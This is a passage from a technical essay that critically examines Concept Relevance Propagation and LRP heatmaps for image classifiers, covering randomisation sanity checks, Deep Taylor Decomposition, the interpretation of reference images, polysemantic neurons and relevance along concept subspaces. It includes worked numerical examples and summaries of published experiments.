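Arras, Osman and Samek had suggested that the loss might dominate only in networks with very many layers. They had found that z-plus heatmaps were good at marking the right object in CLEVR-XAI, a test made up of questions about pictures of simple geometric shapes.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". The heatmaps looked the same. When they changed the question instead, the heatmaps highlighted different parts of the image.

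They trace this to the network's design, which attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image regions. Regions that fit the question then respond more strongly, and the heatmap highlights them whatever the answer. It would be the same if someone altered the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". A heatmap can therefore pass a test of whether it marks the object the question was about without showing why the network gave its answer.

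### Can the theory vouch for the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf also examined Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Achtibat and colleagues cite as LRP's mathematical foundation. Take "fur" again, with pixels of 1 and 3, a bias of −2 and an activation of 2. Any reference point where the two pixels add up to 2 brings the neuron exactly to zero, and there are many of these. Each pixel's credit is its distance from that point, times a slope of 1:

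| Reference point | Credit to first pixel | Credit to second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The z-plus rule corresponds to the first row, but nothing in the theory makes that row more correct than the others.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the output changes at constant rates. The theory's calculation is exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. For example, (0, 0) can't be the reference point for "fur", because the neuron is switched off there and its slope is zero. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region, and the usual rules are applied without checking that the reference points lie inside it. In a small untrained network with 1,000 random inputs, every rule they tested gave some reference points outside the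 region. For the gamma rule, only about 39% of the points passed their check. They argue that deeper networks would do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

The other problem is that a reference point may move when the input changes. Suppose that an upper neuron has activation $h$ and relevance $c(h - r)$, where $r$ is its reference point and $c$ is a constant. To pass this relevance down, the theory needs the rate at which it changes with $h$:

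$$\frac{d}{dh}\, c\,(h - r) = c\,(1 - r')$$

Here $r'$ is the rate at which the reference point moves as $h$ changes. If the reference point is fixed, $r'$ is 0 and the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference point. If it moves, the theory hardly restricts $r'$. Someone could choose $r'$ separately for each neuron to make its relevance large, small or negative. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify virtually any explanation.

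LRP's scores may still be correct, but their derivation from Deep Taylor Decomposition is no evidence for that, so the evidence has to come from experiments such as ablation.

### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defend methods that do badly on randomisation tests. The group includes several of the researchers who introduced LRP. They accept that an explanation should change when the network does, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the change.

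They first point out that a method that drew random dots would score extremely well, because SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and unrelated patterns of noise don't vary together. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so some of the gradient's success may come from that noise rather than from sensitivity to what the network learned.

They also argue that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of it intact. When they randomised one late convolutional layer in a ResNet34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the originals, because the shortcut connections carried the signal around that layer. A faithful explanation should therefore stay similar too. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strongly active channels also tend to remain influential. Suppose two channels with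 activations of 3 and 1 feed into a neuron through random weights that are zero on average. When the stronger channel's contribution is positive, the weaker channel's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

Binder and colleagues compared the methods by occlusion. For three networks, they blurred the 30 regions that each method rated highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the regions that mattered to the prediction considerably better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did.

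These are good reasons not to prefer the gradient just because its heatmaps change more, but they are a weaker defence of z-plus. Sixt and colleagues got nearly identical heatmaps when they explained a different class without randomising the network, so random weights can't explain the similarity. Their comparison of two random starting points didn't use SSIM either. Binder and colleagues don't address the argument about matrix products in their main text, and the occlusion results are compatible with it. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a method can find the important pixels by marking that subject, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Guided Backpropagation did well on occlusion although it is insensitive to the later layers, which suggests that a good occlusion score doesn't rule out this weakness.

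### Later versions of the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. They built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Even Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its heatmaps marked the right object and looked different from those of an untrained network. But every layer of each network had been trained for that network's task, so a method could pass by responding only to the lower layers. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn. In their tests, DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the gradient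 unmodified were all sensitive to randomisation, which fits Sixt and colleagues' results.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from methods with modified backward rules show the input information a network used in its decision, not a score for each input. On this reading, similar heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" would be less surprising, since the network may use the same information to decide for one and against the other. But CRP presents its numbers as scores, and accepting this reading would mean giving up the claim that "dots" contributed more than "red spot".

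The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, randomising the network layer by layer, and found that the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after was low, ignoring signs. The paper took this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but a low correlation can't establish that much, given Binder and colleagues' point about noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, still lists failing this kind of check as the typical weakness of methods with modified backward rules, and gives Guided Backpropagation as its example.

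### What this means for CRP

None of these experiments tested CRP itself, so any conclusions about it are inferences. Achtibat and colleagues write that CRP inherits the basic assumptions and properties of LRP. CRP's mask changes the list of numbers at the start of the pass and leaves every matrix below it unchanged.

Conditional heatmaps may therefore look almost the same for different channels that are active at the same position. If "red spot" and "black eyes" were two such channels in an upper layer, above the three layers from the numerical example, their heatmaps would be (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444). With more layers, the heatmaps would be practically the same. Channels that are active in different parts of the image would still get different heatmaps, because the convergence is mostly local. We can therefore be fairly confident when a heatmap shows that a channel contributed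 through the bird's head, but not when it shows that the channel contributed through the red stripe rather than the eye beside it. The masks on reference images come from the same kind of backward pass, so their finer details should be read with the same caution.

A conditional heatmap is meant to show what its channel picked up from the layers below, so it doesn't need to depend on the layers above. Top-down randomisation is therefore the wrong test for it. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the bottom up may be more informative. For CRP, one could also check that different channels active at the same position have different heatmaps.

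A channel's relevance score, by contrast, depends only on the layers between the channel and the output. In a VGG-16, CRP uses only the epsilon rule above the last convolutional layer (apart from pooling), so scores in that layer should depend on the class. One of Achtibat and colleagues' examples suggests that they do. Several channels in the layer respond to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two that respond to round buttons had positive relevance and the one that responds to laptop keys had negative relevance. For a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. This isn't a clean test, because the photographs differed as well as the classes, but the channels' activations were partly similar in both.

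The Northern Flicker explanation is more doubtful, because the relevance passed through many z-plus convolutions before reaching the five channels. In the ResNet50 that Sixt and colleagues tested, using the plain rule at the top didn't prevent convergence. If the same happens in the bird classifier, "dots" would rank ahead of "red spot" in this photograph for almost any species. The ranking would then show which channels the later layers generally use for such an image, rather than what made the network choose "Northern Flicker".

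The ablation results from Dreyer and colleagues don't rule this out. A z-plus ranking can beat a ranking by activation without depending on the class, as long as it reflects which channels the next few layers use. The z-plus rule did poorly compared with the other LRP rules, as one might expect if it loses information while propagating relevance backward through the network.

To check an explanation, one can run a second backward pass from the logit of another species and compare the two rankings. If the rankings are nearly the same, the epsilon rule is worth trying in the convolutions too.

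## Do the example images show what the channel detects?

Even if CRP's scores are right and channel 10 did support "Northern Flicker" through the bird's head, the name "red spot" could be wrong. People chose it after looking at about eight small pictures. If the pictures came from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, those people saw only the top 0.016% of the ranking.

The name "red spot" may be too narrow. The mark on the flicker's head is a stripe, and the one in its tail, where "red spot" was the second most relevant channel, is a streak. "Red" would fit both marks and the reference images, in which everything still visible after masking is red. Similarly, a channel whose reference images show only black and brown eyes could detect eyes or anything dark and round. Telling these apart requires images of dark, round things that are not eyes, and the reference images may not include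 any.

### What eight pictures can rule out

Any description that fits all the example images could be right, so a careful viewer would look for what the images have in common. In practice, people look at whatever stands out. Achtibat and colleagues were distracted by the red dot on a bird's head in one image and the blue spark on a drilling machine in another. Neither detail appeared in both images, so a comparison should have ruled them out. The channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks, which were less striking.

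Comparing the reference images doesn't help when they have too much in common. Achtibat and colleagues show this with a photograph of a Gray Catbird, taking all the reference images from the bird collection. Two of the top five channels clearly respond to the bird's grey colour. Two others might respond to particular kinds of bird's head, but the researchers couldn't tell. The fifth seems to detect grey birds, but it could also detect straight lines, because many of the birds in its images have long, straight beaks. The researchers blame the lack of variety and suggest adding other photographs, as they did for the flicker channels.

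More photographs help only if they separate features that otherwise occur together. If every red spot in a collection is on a woodpecker's head, beside a black eye and a pointed bill, eighty photographs would show no better than eight which of these features the channel detects. A photograph of a red button on a white shirt would help if the channel responded to it strongly enough to rank it near the top. A woodpecker without any red would help just as much if it ranked low, but a CRP explanation doesn't show low-ranked images.

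Example images can be hard to interpret even when they are varied. A VGG-16 correctly classified a photograph of a koala, and the reference images for its channels came from the much more varied ImageNet. Four of the top five channels had heatmaps on the koala's face, but Achtibat and colleagues couldn't work out what they did there. Three of them might respond to the fur, the eye or both. The other channel seemed to represent some tapered form, with no clear connection to a koala. The lamp shade explanation, with its ambiguous heatmaps, is similarly hard to read. The researchers list several possible causes, including redundant channels, concepts too abstract for people, poor example images and ambiguous heatmaps. They add that a network may not divide up the world as people do.

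Viewers can also explain away pictures that don't fit their interpretation of a channel. The images chosen by relevance suggest that channel 245 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 detects rows of keys, as on a piano or xylophone. One of the sets chosen by activation shows dogs with bright fur. Achtibat and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that light and dark areas also alternate in the fur. That may be right, but one could find a similarity like this between almost any two groups of photographs. A more convincing test would be to predict the channel's response to a new picture, such as one of a zebra crossing, and then measure it.

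### What cropping and masking can hide

Cropping and masking corrected the mistake about the red dot, but both steps make assumptions about the channel. The crop shows the area around the neuron with the highest activation or relevance, even if the images were ranked by the sum over all neurons. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 at each of nineteen positions covered by gravel and 8 at one position with a bottle cap. The gravel contributes 57 of the total of 65 and is the reason the photograph ranks high, but the crop is centred on the bottle cap.

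The mask is only as precise as the heatmap used to make it. If a channel responds to a bird's eye, the mask may leave a red stripe beside the eye visible too. Masks also can't show that a channel responds only when something is absent. For example, red suppresses the bird classifier's channel 38 and blue suppresses its channel 55, but a picture of something green doesn't show either effect.

One can check a mask with little compute by running the masked picture through the network and seeing whether the channel still responds about as strongly as before. If it doesn't, the mask has removed something the response depends on. A similar response is weaker evidence that the mask kept what the channel detects, because the black areas add edges that some channels may respond to. Repeating the check with a blurred background would reduce this problem.

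Sometimes the feature is in the picture but is hard to see. Achtibat and colleagues found that channel 361 in a VGG-16 was highly relevant for photographs of whistles, mops, can openers and other objects, because many of them had a faint white watermark. The published figure has arrows to show readers where it is. Without the channel's heatmaps, someone looking at these photographs would probably have guessed that the channel detects household objects.

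### How well people predict a channel from its pictures

Asking people to predict a channel's response to new photographs tests whether its example images are informative. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, did this for channels throughout Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They showed participants images that activated a channel very strongly and images that activated it very weakly. Participants then chose which of two more photographs they thought would activate the channel strongly, rated their confidence, and learned after each choice whether they were right. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which replicated its findings.

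| Example images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Synthetic | 82% (± 4) |
| Photographs | 92% (± 2) |
| One synthetic image | 65% (± 5) |
| One photograph | 73% (± 4) |

The synthetic images came from a popular feature visualisation method, which optimised them for the channel's average activation. The researchers included photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with the photographs than with the synthetic images, and they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than lay participants. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or for being easy to interpret, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few convenient examples.

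Guessing would be right half the time, so these percentages overstate how often people knew the answer. If we assume people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 92% means they knew it in 84% of cases, and 82% means 64%. With a single photograph, they would have known it in 46% of cases. People tended to do better when they saw both strongly and weakly activating images, and when they saw nine of each instead of one, especially with photographs. CRP shows several images, but only from the top of the ranking, so adding a row from the bottom would be an easy improvement.

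These results support the use of real photographs in CRP, but they don't show that people can name what a channel detects. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking one photograph from among those with the highest activations and the other from among those with the lowest. If the example images all show dogs, a person choosing between a dog and a bus will pick the dog, and will be right whether the channel detects dogs, fur or the colour brown. A test of naming would need pairs of photographs that differ in only one feature, such as a flicker with the red mark and one without it.

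The experiments also did not test photographs with moderate activations, although Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that the most strongly activating images can miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation. This matters because CRP uses those images to explain ordinary ones, in which a channel may be highly relevant even though its activation is far below that of its reference images. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of an apple neuron that might respond to red, green and yellow apples, whole or cut in half. If red apples activate it slightly more than the others and the dataset contains many of them, all eight reference images will show red apples, and a viewer will name the neuron "red fruit". One could avoid this by sampling images from several levels of activation, or by grouping the strongly activating images by similarity and showing some from each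 group, as some earlier researchers did. The problem is worse for channels that respond to unrelated things.

People may also find newer networks harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar large experiment on nine networks, using the two most common methods of showing what a unit detects. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets made the units easier to interpret, and the latest models seemed less interpretable than older ones. Achtibat and colleagues write that, in their experience, concepts are more distinct in more accurate models, and more distinct in networks like VGG than in ResNets. The claim about accuracy is hard to reconcile with the experiment, which measured interpretability rather than relying on researchers' impressions. Most of CRP's published example images come from VGG-16 and ResNet34,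 so one shouldn't expect equally readable images from current models.

None of this tests RelMax, because Borowski and colleagues chose photographs by activation and asked people about activation. People might even do worse on that task with images chosen by relevance, especially for channels such as 350, where the two criteria pick very different photographs. In a fair test of RelMax, people would judge in which of two photographs the channel contributes more to the class.

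### Are images chosen by relevance guaranteed to matter?

The guarantee that Achtibat and colleagues give, that images chosen by relevance play an important role in the model's decisions, can't hold for channels that hardly matter. Even for a channel that matters a great deal, RelMax can pass over the photographs in which it matters most. Take the earlier network with output $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, which effectively checks whether at least one of two channels is active, and apply the plain rule to three photographs:

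| Photograph | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Relevance of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Very faint example | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the clear example the ReLU outputs zero, so it passes no relevance down to the channels. RelMax therefore represents channel $a$ with the faint example and ranks the clear one last, whereas ActMax would select the clear one. Under z-plus, $a$ has a relevance of 0 in all three photographs because the ReLU never contributes positively to the output, so RelMax could not rank them.

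RelMax also inherits the dependence of z-plus scores on how the network is built. Suppose the score for "dog" is "fur" plus twice "eye". Photograph A has "fur" at 4 and "eye" at 1, so its score is 6. Photograph B has "fur" at 3 and no eye, so its score is 3. Under z-plus, "fur" has a relevance of 4 in A and 3 in B, and RelMax picks A to illustrate it. Now replace "eye" with two identical copies, with weights of 10 and −8. The score stays the same for every possible image, but z-plus ignores the −8, so the relevance of "fur" in A is now

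$$\frac{4}{4 + 10} \times 6 \approx 1.7$$

In B it is still 3, so RelMax now picks B. The network and the channel compute what they did before, but the example image has changed. ActMax would choose A both times, and so would RelMax with the plain rule.

The separate sets of images for each class have a further problem in networks where the z-plus rule gives a channel roughly the same share of the relevance whichever class is explained. The channel's relevance is then roughly that share multiplied by the class logit. Ranking photographs by their relevance to "dog" therefore favours those with a high "dog" logit in which the channel is heavily used for any purpose. A dog on a large lawn could become the top example of how "grass" supports "dog", which is the mistake that class-specific RelMax should prevent. The published sets for strawberries, ambulances and hens are safer, because they come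 from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, and only the epsilon rule is used above it. For a layer in the middle of a ResNet, one should check that the sets differ by more than the logits would explain.

### Pictures that someone has tampered with

Another weakness of synthetic images is that someone can change them without much effect on the network's behaviour. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes how to retrain a network so that activation maximisation produces a different image for one chosen feature. The training shapes the feature's gradient in a region of input space called a tunnel, so that the search for a maximally activating image goes where the manipulator wants. It also penalises changes in the layer's activations, so that the network still represents images much as before.

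A toy example shows why both are possible at once. Suppose an image is a single number, all real photographs lie between 5 and 10, and a channel's activation equals that number. Gradient ascent starts from noise near 0 and climbs towards 10. Someone then retrains the network so that the activation rises as the number falls between −4 and 3, without changing the activation for numbers from 5 upwards. Gradient ascent now starts at 0 and moves down to −4. The resulting image doesn't reflect the channel's response to photographs, which hasn't changed.

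Choosing real photographs by activation avoids this attack, since the photographs and their activations stay nearly the same. The attack targets activation maximisation, so it doesn't show whether RelMax is vulnerable. The example with two copies of "eye" suggests that RelMax has a different weakness. Someone could deliberately add cancelling copies to change which photographs represent a channel, and this would not show in the network's predictions. Merging batch normalisation layers beforehand, as Achtibat and colleagues do, wouldn't remove the copies. Comparing the RelMax images under z-plus with those under the epsilon rule is one way to look for them.

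### How much of a generated picture comes from the generator?

Methods that make images need some preference for natural-looking ones, and that preference decides everything the channel doesn't. Split a picture into the part the channel reads, $u$, and everything else, $v$. The method looks for the picture that maximises

$$L(u) + \lambda \log p(u, v)$$

where $L$ is the activation, $p$ is how likely the generator considers the picture, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that preference. The activation doesn't depend on $v$, so the method fills in whatever the generator considers most likely to accompany $u$. This is how waves and shells can end up in a picture for a channel that detects only sand.

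The preference also affects $u$ itself. Suppose a channel's activation equals the amount of red in the picture, a typical picture has 2 units of red, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared distance from 2. The best amount of red is then $2 + 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the picture has 12 units of red. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it has 3, barely more than is typical, and a viewer might not notice the red. The generator's share therefore grows with $\lambda$, which people often adjust until the pictures look good.

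One can estimate the generator's influence by generating two images from the same noise, one with the activation term and one without it. Details that appear in both probably come from the generator. Augustin and colleagues generate pairs of images with high and low activation for the same neuron, which allow a similar comparison. But a detail that appears only in the high-activation image could still be a side effect. For example, adding sand to an image makes waves more likely to appear, even if the channel ignores waves. Testing the channel on real photographs that contain only sand or only waves would show which of them it detects.

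### Scoring a text label

Several methods name channels automatically. One older method, Network Dissection, compares the map of a channel's activations with outlines that people have drawn around objects and textures, and picks the best match. It can only find concepts that someone has outlined. MILAN describes a channel's masked reference images in ordinary language. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that such descriptions may be more objective than each user's own reading. They are more consistent, but misleading pictures will produce misleading descriptions. In their user study, the researchers showed each channel's pictures with a label suggested by MILAN, which they had refined when necessary. The study therefore doesn't show what participants would have understood from the pictures alone.

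*CoSy* (2024) introduces a way to score a channel's label without asking people. A text-to-image model generates pictures of what the label describes, and the method compares the channel's activations on these with its activations on random control photographs from ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the channel more. One score is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the channel more than a random control photograph does, counting ties as half. A useless label would score about 0.5, and a label whose pictures all activate the channel more than every control photograph would score 1.

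The AUC is lower for labels that are too broad, but not for labels that are too narrow. Suppose a channel responds equally to anything red and to nothing else, and 5% of the control photographs contain something red.

| Label | Generated pictures that contain red | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| "red things" | 100% | 0.975 |
| "strawberries" | 100% | 0.975 |
| "fruit" | 30% | 0.625 |

The label "strawberries" scores as well as the correct one, although the channel also responds to fire engines. Similarly, if channel 10 in the bird classifier detects anything red, "red spot" would score as well as "red". Catching such overly narrow labels would require checking whether they fit the control photographs that activate the channel strongly.

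The score also depends on the generator. If it usually draws woodpeckers with red heads, "woodpecker" will score well for a channel that detects red. A label may score badly only because the generator can't draw it, as might happen with "tapered form". *LINE* (2026), a newer method in which a language model improves a label over several rounds, also generates images of concepts and uses CoSy in its evaluation. When a labelling method and its test both depend on generated images, they may share errors that make the label's score too high.

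CoSy also measures what activates a channel, which isn't necessarily what the network uses it for. Channel 55 responds to green at least as strongly as to yellow, so "green" should score at least as well as "yellow", although Achtibat and colleagues think the channel's true purpose is to detect yellow. One could test that claim without example images or relevance scores by switching the channel off and checking whether the classifier's accuracy falls more for yellow birds than for green ones.

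## Does one channel correspond to one concept?

The label "red spot" fits channel 10 only if the channel detects nothing else and the network can detect red spots without other channels. CRP usually assumes both for simplicity, although Achtibat and colleagues write that we should generally expect sets of channels to encode a concept. Some channels in a set might be redundant, while others might represent the concept only in combination.

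### Channels that respond to unrelated things

A channel or neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNets trained on ImageNet. One neuron responded to shaggy dogs and mazes, and another to lipstick and wild boar. Other cases were less clear, such as a neuron that responded to white spots on dark, round objects and on birds' wings, which could also be described as a single concept. Some neurons seemed to detect only one thing, such as lines or the structure of coral.

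Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron appears in a CRP explanation of a terrier photograph. Its relevance may be correct and its heatmap may highlight the terrier's coat, but if mazes dominate its reference images, a reader will conclude that the network detected a maze-like pattern in the fur. RelMax can avoid this by ranking images separately for each class, which would show terriers for "terrier" and hedges for "maze". But it can't separate two features that support the same class. If a neuron responded to thick fur and to snow, for example, both could count towards "husky".

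The method in *PURE* splits such a neuron according to the lower-layer neurons that feed it. It builds on the same idea as CRP's graphs of lower-layer channels, but starts from the neuron's activation instead of a class score. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ most, it calculates how much each lower neuron $i$ contributed:

$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

It then groups the images by these lists of contributions, using a standard clustering algorithm, and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

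Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron has two inputs, "hair" and "parallel lines". Two dog photographs have contributions of (6, 0) and (5, 1), and two maze photographs have (0, 6) and (1, 5). Clustering separates the dogs from the mazes, with averages of (5.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5.5). A new photograph with contributions of (4, 1) is closer to the dog average, so its explanation would show only dogs as examples. A photograph of a dog sitting in a maze might have contributions of (3, 3), which is equally far from both averages, but the method would still assign it to one group.

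Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to test whether the cropped images within each group looked alike. Their groups were more distinct than those from clustering the layer's activations, and nearly as distinct as those based on DINOv2, a vision model that they ran on the crops. Activations did worse because they reflect everything in an image. For example, one neuron detected vegetation on the horizon, but some of its images also contained a boat or an aeroplane, which made their activations differ even though the neuron was detecting the same thing.

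Purer groups make example images easier to interpret, but the researchers didn't test whether the split neurons matter to predictions. The clustering also returns as many groups as the user requests (two in the main tests), even for a neuron that detects only one thing. If one adds the clustering to CRP, the neuron's whole relevance score goes to the group the image resembles most, rather than being divided between the groups.

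### Several channels that respond to the same thing

Achtibat and colleagues looked for channels with related functions by comparing activation maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. For channels $p$ and $q$, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two maps in each of $q$'s reference images and averaged the results. They then did the same with $p$'s reference images and took the mean of the two averages. The similarity is 1 if the channels always respond in the same places and in the same proportions, and 0 if they never respond in the same place. For example, activations of (4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1) have a similarity of 1.

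One cluster of similar channels had reference images of typewriter and laptop keys, round buttons on remote controls and telephones, dials, and roof shingles photographed at an angle. Merging these channels into one concept, such as "buttons", would make explanations shorter but hide each channel's separate relevance. For the photographs of a remote control and a laptop discussed earlier, the table gives the relevance of four of these channels to the correct class.

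| Channel | Reference images | Relevance to "remote control" | Relevance to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

All four channels activated in both photographs, partly in the same places, so they share a general concept. Channel 446 had little relevance to either class, but it was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". The network therefore seems to use the differences between the channels to tell the classes apart. Merging the channels into one "buttons" concept would hide this. For example, if their relevances to "remote control" were 3, 2, −4 and 0, the merged concept would have a relevance of 1 and seem almost unimportant.

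The researchers didn't switch these channels off to confirm their roles. Explaining why a single photograph got one label and not the other would also be a cleaner comparison. *Contrastive Concept Importance* does something similar by attributing the gap between two logits to automatically extracted concepts. CRP could do it by subtracting a channel's relevance to one label from its relevance to the other. If channel 94 had a relevance of 2 to "remote control" and −1 to "laptop" in the same photograph, it would contribute 3 to the gap between their logits.

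### The scores depend on the axes

A layer with 512 channels describes each position in an image with 512 numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with one axis per channel. CRP divides relevance along those axes. But the next layer computes weighted sums of the channels, and a weighted sum can respond to any direction in the space, including directions between the axes. A network can therefore represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of channels.

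Take two channels with activations of 3 and 1, and a score $y = a_1 + a_2$, which is 4. The plain rule gives the channels relevances of 3 and 1. Now describe the same point with axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The score is now $y = \sqrt{2}\, b_1$. Each image's score is unchanged, but all the relevance falls on one axis.

| Axes | Values | Relevances |
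|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Turned by 45° | 2.83, −1.41 | 4, 0 |
| Turned by 31.7° | 3.08, −0.73 | 4.24, −0.24 |

The first row suggests that two concepts contributed, the second that only one did, and the third that one concept worked slightly against the other.

Ablation can check the relevances once someone has chosen the axes, but it doesn't tell us which row to prefer, because every row here would pass. Removing the channels one at a time lowers the score by 3 and by 1. Removing the two axes at 45 degrees one at a time lowers it by 4 and by 0, matching their relevances. One practical difference is that removing $b_1$ leaves channel activations of 1 and −1, and a channel that ends in a ReLU never has an activation of −1.

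The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which is also a reason to think that the channels are not just any set of axes. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the labelling method based on outlined objects, tested whether channels match more human concepts than other axes do. It applied random rotations to the 256 channels of a layer in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. The further the new axes were from the original channels, the fewer human concepts they matched.

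Channels are therefore better than random directions, but another set of directions could be better still. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that didn't seem to implement a simple algorithm when examined neuron by neuron. After a change of axes, each hidden dimension equalled one of the network's inputs, and the network matched the algorithm. The paper concludes that each neuron can take part in several concepts and each concept can involve several neurons.

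### Measuring relevance along other directions

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, calculate relevance for any set of perpendicular directions. They insert an extra layer into the network that rotates the activations onto new axes and then rotates them back, so the predictions don't change. Relevance passes backwards through this layer by the plain LRP rule. If $U_k$ contains the axes for concept $k$, its relevance is

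$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Here $a$ is the list of channel activations and $c$ is each channel's relevance divided by its activation. Under the plain rule, $c$ is the gradient. For a single axis, the formula multiplies the activations' component along the axis by how much the score responds in that direction. In the example, $c$ is (1, 1), and the 45-degree axis gets a relevance of 2.83 × 1.41 = 4. The axes are perpendicular and cover the whole space, so the concepts' relevances add up to the total relevance of the original channels.

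A concept can have several axes, which together form a subspace. The researchers propose two ways to choose them. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the one or few directions with the highest average relevance to a class. For the single image in the example, it would give the axis at 31.7 degrees. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions with the largest activations, whether or not the network uses them.

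Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by making a heatmap from a single direction and removing image patches in the order the heatmap ranked them. They compared this with heatmaps from the most relevant channel (the unit CRP would rank first), a random direction, the first PCA direction, and all the activations. A lower test score means the class score fell faster as patches were removed.

| What the heatmap used | VGG-16, TorchVision | VGG-16, NetDissect | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
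|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA direction | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

The most relevant channel always beat a random direction, and PRCA always beat the channel. The difference was large on the VGG-16s but within the error bars on the ResNet18. On one VGG-16, PRCA also did better than channel selection when the comparison used several directions or channels.

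This is good reason to think that the evidence for a class doesn't lie along a single channel, but it gives no reason to think that the PRCA direction is one concept. The best direction for "basketball" could combine the ball, the players and the court, since combining them would raise its relevance.

The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), therefore divides the activation space into several subspaces, each chosen to have very high relevance in some images of the class. For "basketball", it divided a VGG-16 layer into four, and their heatmaps marked the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Each of these concepts takes up a quarter of the layer's dimensions, far more than a single channel. DRSA also favours solutions in which the subspaces have similar total relevance, so a balanced result doesn't show that the network relies equally on all four.

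Chormai and colleagues evaluated DRSA by simultaneously removing the patches that each of the four heatmaps rated highest, with lower scores being better. On the TorchVision VGG-16, DRSA scored 2.81, random subspaces scored 4.07, and sets of channels that Network Dissection had matched to the same concept scored 3.36. However, when they calculated relevance with approximate Shapley values instead of LRP, random subspaces scored better than these sets of channels on both VGG-16s. Heatmaps also score better on this test when they mark different places. If one subspace represented the redness of the flicker's stripe and another its shape, their heatmaps would overlap and they would score badly, even though they would be separate concepts.

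### Directions that are not perpendicular

Concept directions don't have to be at right angles to each other. In the first layer of the bird classifier, green activates channels 38 and 55, while yellow activates channel 55 and suppresses channel 38. If we treat the responses as equally strong and list channel 38 first, green is the direction (1, 1) and yellow is (0, 1).

Suppose a greenish-yellow feather gives activations of 3 in channel 38 and 5 in channel 55, and a later neuron detects yellow by subtracting channel 38 from channel 55. Its output is 2, with channel 38 contributing −3 and channel 55 contributing 5. We can also write the activations as 3 units of green and 2 units of yellow. The subtraction cancels the green, so green contributes 0 and yellow contributes 2, which describes what the neuron does much more clearly.

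In general, we can write activations as a sum of directions $d_k$ in amounts $u_k$, and calculate each concept's relevance from the amount and the score's response to the direction:

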